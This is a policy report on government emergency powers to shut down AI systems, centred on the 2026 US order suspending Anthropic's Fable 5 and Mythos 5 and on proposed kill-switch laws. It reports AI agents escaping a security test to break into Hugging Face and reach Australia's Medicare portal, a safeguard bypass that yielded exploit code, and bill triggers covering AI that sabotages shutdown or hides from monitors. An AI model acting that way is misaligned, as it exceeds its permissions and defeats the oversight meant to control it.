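A shutdown order is a government's legally binding instruction to restrict, suspend or stop an AI system. A government may be able to issue one when the people running the system can't or won't stop it. Few governments have a law written for such emergencies, so officials look for authority in laws on trade, product safety, privacy or national security. For example, the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models relied on export-control law.

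### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

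Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, tested Fable 5 that week. Despite the safeguards, its researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials during an unrelated call on June 11. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

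The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic let that deadline pass. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, say the written order set the 90-minute deadline, but on Axios' timeline Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to comply with that order.

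### The power that Commerce used

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter:

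- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country.

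Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, not because Lutnick ordered it to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the models withdrawn from everyone. They had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, which makes the argument plausible but doesn't prove what they intended when they wrote the letter.

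### Is using a model an export?

Export law fits a model's parameters fairly well, because anyone who obtains the parameter file can run the model abroad. But Anthropic's customers receive only the model's replies, not the file. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access within the law, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

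Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could defend itself by arguing that access to a model might eventually give away the technology. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct much of the original program from it.

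Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build a hacking tool. This argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than barring every foreigner from the whole model. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide restriction.

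The procedure was also in dispute. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required.

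No court has ruled on the order, so Commerce's authority to issue it remains uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The legal uncertainty did not delay the halt, because Anthropic faced penalties if it kept the models running while it argued about the law.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

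White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that a partner trusted by both sides had found a serious bypass. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for the company's cooperation, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

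Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws. It had tested the safeguards with the government before release, and a person close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected to the launch. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and that developers could hardly release any new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

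Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic on the bypass itself. The company reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and gave Moussouris the report.

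The government has published less. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre agreed that both Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials may still have reasonably worried, more broadly, that somebody would find a worse bypass, which Anthropic also considers likely eventually. Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how much weight that worry deserved.

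The government's motives are also hard to judge because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court.

### What customers lost

Anthropic said it was withdrawing a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online, so many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that switching might require new checks on data handling, promises to customers and sector rules. Some companies also had to find out whether they were affected, because their software could adopt the newest model automatically. The law firm advised them to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models.

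The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so few institutions can have depended on it heavily. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have done much more damage.

Security teams lost Mythos 5, a tool meant mainly for finding flaws in their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

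### How Anthropic got the models back

Restoring access took 18 days and happened in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when he removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

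Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. After the model returned, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

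The company also made commitments about future models:

- Government evaluators will get early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses, because governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

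The order also gave other developers a reason to cooperate. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. One person familiar with the matter, speaking to Axios, called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Having shut down one model, the government can influence later releases through informal requests, which the public may never learn about.

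### Could export control halt an institutional disruption?

The Anthropic case shows that a state can halt a hosted model within hours, without a formal hearing, under a law written for another purpose. The order worked because one American company ran both models or controlled access to them, and chose to comply. The same power would be poorly suited to most disruptions of institutions.

Suppose an American benefits agency uses a hosted model to decide claims, and the model starts refusing valid ones. The agency's staff are American and no foreign government is involved, so a licence requirement for foreigners gives Commerce no proper basis for stopping the refusals. If Commerce restricted the model anyway, it would also disrupt every agency where the model worked well.

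If a group abroad used the model to send the agency thousands of false claims, Commerce could require a licence for serving that group. The developer would still have to identify the group's accounts, and it could then suspend them under its own terms without waiting for an order.

If developers learned to check users' nationality, they would keep serving Americans under an export control, and any disruption Americans were causing would continue. Commerce may have nothing to license if a model is open-weight, because the regulations exempt widely published software.

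### The European Union's route

The EU has powers written specifically for AI. They give companies more opportunity to respond than Anthropic had, and usually take longer to use. Which power applies depends on whether the fault is in a particular system or in the general-purpose model underneath it.

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to act first. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the institutions using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities. Like the duties on human oversight, Article 20 does not apply to benefits systems until December 2027.

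Article 79 covers what happens when a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, has good reason to think an AI system presents such a risk:

1. The authority evaluates the system. The Act sets no deadline for this.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority can choose the deadline, up to a maximum of 15 working days. The company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an order, unless the matter is too urgent.
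3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.
4. Other countries and the European Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system too.

A benefits system that made 2,000 wrong decisions an hour would make 240,000 in fifteen eight-hour days, so an authority would need to set a much shorter deadline. The authority also has to find a breach, and until the high-risk rules apply, it would have to rely on other parts of the Act, such as the ban on certain manipulative practices. A system that misapplied a benefits rule might not breach any of these provisions.

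Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie many products. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when it can't get the answers it needs from the developer's documents, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through the programming interface or to the source code. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

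The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and can accept binding commitments instead of a restriction. That would suit a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the two sides disagreed about how serious a bypass was. It would do little if a single agency had given a sound model bad instructions, because the model itself would pose no systemic risk.

No European authority is publicly known to have used these articles to restrict a model, though the Commission's powers are only a few months old.

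European regulators have acted faster under data-protection law, which lets them temporarily or permanently ban an organisation from processing personal data. Italy's authority used this power to ban ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 of that year, after giving people more information about how it used their data and a way to object. In January 2025, the same authority issued an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

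Data-protection law may currently be the better emergency tool against a faulty benefits system, because the system can't decide a claim without personal data. The data-protection authority can also direct its order at the benefits agency, which leaves the model available to everyone else.

### Emergency powers in the United States, Australia and China

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US president block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the Act an even weaker basis than export control for restricting a model, partly because it protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The president might use the Act against a foreign company that runs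 disruptive agents, but could hardly use it against an American agency's own software.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities or take control of them if he proclaims a war or threat of war. Congress wrote the section for telephone and telegraph lines, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to the internet. Even if it covered a data centre's connections, closing them would also cut off the other customers there.

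Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 fits disruptions of institutions more closely. During a serious incident, the government can direct the company responsible for a critical asset to take or stop an action. It can do this only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, no other regulatory system offers an effective response, and the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. In a cyber incident, the government's signals intelligence agency can intervene in the company's computers as a last resort.

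Under these powers, the government could tell a bank to disconnect an agent that was sending false payments. The Act covers sectors such as finance, energy, health care and data storage, but not courts, election bodies or benefits agencies. It might still apply to a data-storage company that serves one of those bodies. Officials also need to know about an incident before they can use the powers, and in the case of the Medicare portal they did not know for months.

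China's interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require providers to stop generating illegal content when they discover it and to restrict or cut off users who break the law. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that use AI only internally. The measures could cover a chatbot that gives citizens wrong advice about benefits, but probably not the software that caseworkers use to decide claims.

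The table applies each power to the two disruptions of a benefits agency, assuming that the agency is in the country concerned.

| Power | The agency's own system refuses valid claims | Outsiders flood the agency with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| US export control | Poor fit, because the users are American | Could bar foreign senders from an American hosted model |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Good fit once the high-risk rules apply, but may take weeks | Poor fit, because the senders may be misusing a lawful system |
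| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Useful only if the model itself poses a systemic risk | Could restrict the model, but senders may switch to another |
| EU data-protection law | Good fit, because it can bind the agency directly | Requires an operator the authority can identify and reach |
| US economic powers | No use without a foreign interest | Could block dealings with a named foreign sender |
| US communications powers | Too broad, and limited to war or threat of war | Too broad, and limited to war or threat of war |
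| Australian infrastructure directions | Probably unavailable, though a bank or hospital is covered | Could bind a data-storage company that hosts the agents |
| China's generative AI rules | Probably unavailable if the system is internal | Could make a public AI service cut off the sender |

A minister can usually tell a public agency, such as a benefits agency, to stop using its own software without invoking any of these laws, because the agency belongs to the government. The Australian government ended its disputed method of raising robodebts this way. Courts and election bodies are different, because their independence protects the public from the government of the day. If a minister ordered an election body to switch off its software during a count, voters would have little means of telling whether the minister was stopping a fault or interfering with the result.

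## Proposed laws for an emergency shutdown power

To stop Fable 5 in June 2026, US officials had to treat access to a hosted model as an export. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London have proposed laws written specifically for AI emergencies. The proposals differ mainly in who would control a shutdown. Some would let a minister or state official order one, while others would only require developers to be able to shut down their own systems.

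### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Lieu introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency.

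The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, so these figures could change quickly.

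Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps when writing the detailed rules, such as throttling the system, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

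- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters.

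None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to expose a system's flaws in a controlled environment.

Only one of the four triggers requires deaths or financial damage, so the government could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. But something must already have gone wrong, so a convincing warning that a system is about to cause a disaster would not be enough for an order.

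An order would then proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This could range from suspending one account to shutting down the system.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It also preserves the model's parameters and activity records, notifies users where it can, and confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
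4. The department checks compliance through an audit, inspection or other technical review. The Secretary also has to report the order to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
6. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails.
7. The company can ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

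The compliance check would fill a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI found a little-used version of its research model still running ten days after the first alert, and nobody outside the company was responsible for looking for one.

A company that used its full 48 hours to appeal could wait a week for a decision from the same official who gave the order. The bill does not require the company to wait for that decision before going to court, but it sets no deadline for the court. Only the company can appeal under the bill, so a hospital or benefits agency that lost access to the model could not, even if the company accepted the order.

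A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The $20 million fine would be ruinous for a company that only just met the revenue threshold, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would be about a seventh of daily revenue. Against a company that large, the Secretary's power to refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue, may matter more.

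### Leaving the switch with the developer

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a less intrusive law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the company would be responsible for using it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean sponsors the House version.

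On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill to advance, nor a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders or a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

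Kennedy's approach, a legal duty to have a shutdown switch, makes sense if developers have no way to stop their systems. It would help much less when a developer can stop a system but doesn't recognise the danger. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run could continue, and the duty would not have changed their judgement.

California's legislature had already passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. This requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to shut down open-weight models that other people were running.

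Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms apply to H.R. 9917, whose $100 million threshold does not depend on what a system does. SB 53, the AI safety law that Newsom signed in 2025, left out the shutdown requirement.

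### California tries again

Newsom returned to the idea after the hacking incidents of 2026. On September 18 he signed an executive order asking state officials to study a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models. The order did not require any company to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Officials and outside experts had until November 16 to recommend changes to state law.

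On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report's recommendation that the state itself be able to order an immediate shutdown, which went further than SB 1047. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could issue an emergency order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. After each order, the state's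 emergency services office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

The power is meant for cases in which a developer can't or won't contain a dangerous system, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On November 23, California Governor Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers could not propose new bills until they returned on December 7, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The proposal may survive a missed deadline, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

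### The UK's last-resort powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a power to shut down AI through the data centres that run it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre. Sobel's eleven co-sponsors include Labour and Conservative MPs, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent.

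The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. That risk could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The harm need not have happened yet, so a British minister could act on a threat that would not justify an order under H.R. 9917.

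NC12 would also require operators to have equipment that could carry out a shutdown, have a secure way to receive the order and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen. Because the amendment works through data centres, it could reach an open-weight model that a customer was running there, but not the same model on a server abroad, even if agents on that server were attacking a British hospital.

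The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days of giving a direction. If an operator failed to comply, the government could close its premises or turn off its systems, and the operator could then apply to the High Court. The court could cancel the measures or order compensation, which H.R. 9917 doesn't mention.

The UK government has refused to take such a power, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI. The cyber security bill, as first introduced, already gave ministers a more general power to direct regulated organisations when national security was at risk. NC12 would add an explicit power over AI and, probably more usefully, a duty to practise using it.

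| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it | What can be stopped | What appeal exists | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident that has already occurred outside testing | An account, all access or the whole system | Petition within 48 hours, and review in the D.C. Circuit | Not law; expires with this Congress in January 2027 |
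| AI Emergency Button Act | Mainly the developer | A system that has become uncontrollable | Advanced models sold in the US | No government order to appeal | Not law; Paul blocked the fast-track attempt |
| UK amendment NC12 | Secretary of State | Reasonable belief that a compromise involving AI poses a catastrophic risk | An AI system or a whole data centre | High Court, after enforcement action | No decision by June 3, 2026, the latest recorded status; the government refuses the power |
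| Newsom's order of September 18, and the report it produced | The order gives nobody a switch; the report favours state officials | For the report's proposed power, an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | A dangerous AI model | Court review, with the shutdown in force meanwhile | Administration has drafted a bill; lawmakers due back December 7 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The developer | No specific trigger; a duty to have the capability | Models and copies under the developer's control | No shutdown order to appeal | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

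### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The attack helped draw attention to the House bill, but the bill might not apply to it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in ExploitGym, a structured test. A lawyer for the company could argue that everything the agents did happened during testing and was therefore exempt.

The government could reply that an attack on another company's computers is "outside" a test, whatever the agents were supposed to be doing. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

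The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million from it, and OpenAI did neither with the research model behind most of the attack. An order that covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, would have left most of the agents running.

The published text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind. They could fix the testing exemption by applying it only while a system and its effects stay inside the test environment. The revenue rule is harder to fix because it also protects small companies and academic researchers. One option is to cover every sufficiently capable model at a company that already meets the threshold, including models it hasn't released.

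Even a better definition would not have stopped the attack, which ended a week before OpenAI realised it was responsible. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. If OpenAI's 15 days had begun on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4. California's panel wants to shorten the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would have made the report due on July 22. Officials could then have checked OpenAI's shutdown while the company was still finding copies.

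Earlier reports would help victims only if someone passed the information on to them. OpenAI had logged its agents' access to the Australian Medicare portal by August 12. If that access had counted as an incident under the bill, Homeland Security would have known by August 27, two weeks before Services Australia received OpenAI's email. But the bill doesn't require the department or the company to warn the victim, and it exempts nonpublic information in these reports from freedom-of-information laws.

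### Slow harm to a benefits system or an election

Suppose a benefits agency uses a covered model that wrongly refuses 40 claims a day, and each refusal costs the claimant $5,000. At $200,000 a day, the damage would take 500 days to reach the bill's $100 million threshold, and it would count only if the Secretary treated all 20,000 refusals as one occurrence. If a few claimants died after losing their income, investigators might struggle to prove that the refusals had caused the deaths.

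The loss-of-control trigger might let the Secretary intervene even if the threshold isn't met. The agency told the system to apply benefits law correctly, and the system is disobeying in a setting that a judge might consider high-stakes. However, the bill lists disobedience only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, and a system that misreads a rule may be pursuing the intended goal badly. If every such mistake counted as a loss of control, the Secretary could intervene in almost any serious software error at a large AI company.

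An order could in principle require the developer only to suspend the agency's account. But the agency can already stop using the model, and its minister can usually tell it to. A federal order would be useful mainly if the agency denied there was a problem.

The bill may also be difficult to apply to election interference. A political group could use several models to send voters thousands of false messages about where to vote, which might change the result without killing anyone or causing measurable financial damage. The models would be doing what their operator intended but not what their developers intended. The bill doesn't make clear whose intention counts, so lawyers would be arguing about that while people voted.

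California's proposal would not help much with either case. Its panel considered only catastrophic risk, which state law currently defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. Jefferson Public Radio notes that the report leaves out harms such as automated discrimination. NC12 would apply only when there is both a security or operational compromise and a catastrophic risk, and a quiet error in a benefits system is unlikely to produce either.

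Leaving these harms out makes sense because emergency powers let officials act first and justify themselves later. That risk is worth taking when an attack is spreading by the hour. A benefits error that has lasted for months leaves time for an investigation and a hearing. An election leaves less time, but a government with a candidate in the race is poorly placed to decide which AI services must go offline.

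### The supporters' case

No federal law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down its own model. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that H.R. 9917 would close this gap by requiring the largest companies to maintain that ability and letting the government order its use after a serious incident. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, and expects developers that have them to release products faster and win customers in more sensitive industries. That is plausible if customers trust the control, but they may be less keen on a model that the government can order shut down.

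The June order against Anthropic is a better argument, because it showed that the US government will shut down a model without a dedicated law if officials are worried enough. H.R. 9917 would have required them to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress. If the bypass exposed minor software flaws, as Anthropic says, it probably would not have met any of the bill's four triggers.

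However, the bill's procedure wouldn't be the only way to shut down a model. Officials who couldn't satisfy its triggers could still try export-control law, which has weaker safeguards. To prevent this, Congress would have to restrict the other powers too.

### Unclear triggers

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because a broad mandate could extend to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a tool for checking prescriptions. H.R. 9917 mostly avoids this problem through its cost and revenue thresholds, though a large company's prescription tool could still fall under the bill if it used a covered model.

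Its triggers are harder to defend because they may be too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack, yet broad enough to include very minor events. The rule on concealment has no minimum level of harm, so an agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor would technically give the Secretary grounds for an order. The order would have to be proportionate, but companies and officials could disagree about what that meant for an incident that harmed nobody.

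The bill lets the Secretary update which companies and systems it covers, but not what counts as an incident. The courts would therefore have to settle the ambiguities in that definition, perhaps for the first time during an emergency. Lawmakers could resolve some of them in advance by adding worked examples to the bill, including an agent that escapes from a test.

### Abuse by the executive

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* accepts that an AI emergency might justify extraordinary measures, but warns that officials could invoke them before a real emergency exists. It recommends objective triggers and limits on the power's scope and duration. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning should not be enough to trigger the power without independent scrutiny.

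The concern is reasonable for H.R. 9917. An order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would have no explicit duty to lift it when the danger ends. The government could use the threat of a shutdown to get concessions from a company, as some people believe it did with Anthropic. The company might give in quietly instead of spending weeks offline while a court considered its case. California's proposal is better on this point because officials would have to end an order once the immediate danger passed.

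Refusing to pass a shutdown law doesn't remove the danger of abuse, though. Cato points out that many state emergency laws, written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, already cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These laws may let a governor suspend regulations or take over private property. Several states limited such powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. A shutdown law could include a similar limit from the start, for example by making orders expire after seven days unless a judge renews them.

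### Damage to services that depend on the model

A government that misjudges an incident in good faith can still cause a lot of harm. Suppose 200 hospitals use one model to summarise patients' notes, and the Secretary shuts it down because an agent running on the same model has attacked a bank. The hospitals lose their summaries even though their use of the model had caused no problems.

H.R. 9917 addresses this risk, but mostly at the wrong stage. The Secretary must consider backups and possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an actual order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to compare the incident with the harm that the order itself would cause. Users would receive notice where practicable, but perhaps only once the model was already off.

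Because the developer can suspend a single account, an order in this example could cut off only the agent's account and leave the hospitals connected. California would require officials to choose the least restrictive effective measure, which would give the developer a clearer basis for proposing that solution. But a developer that lacks the necessary controls, as Anthropic did in June, could not carry out a narrow order, however it was worded.

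### Developers abroad

Kennedy's bill would apply to models sold in the United States, wherever the developer is based, so a foreign company that wants American customers would have a reason to comply. H.R. 9917 could also cover a foreign company that met its thresholds, and it lets the Secretary investigate abroad where other laws allow. A fine of $20 million a day would be difficult to collect from a company with no American assets.

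Open-weight models create a larger gap in coverage. H.R. 9917 could apply to a company that earned $500 million by hosting one commercially, but not to the thousands of people running copies for themselves. Critics can fairly argue that the law would burden compliant companies while leaving these copies unregulated.

An emergency shutdown law could be worthwhile even if it couldn't stop every system. Most people who use the strongest closed models reach them through a few American companies, so a power that works on those companies would cover some of the most serious incidents. But it would be a mistake for an institution to reduce its own defences because such a law existed.

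### Trump's opposition and the next Congress

President Trump has opposed stricter regulation throughout this debate. When asked on September 13 about slowing AI down, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece strongly critical of him. The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in the same week he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China.

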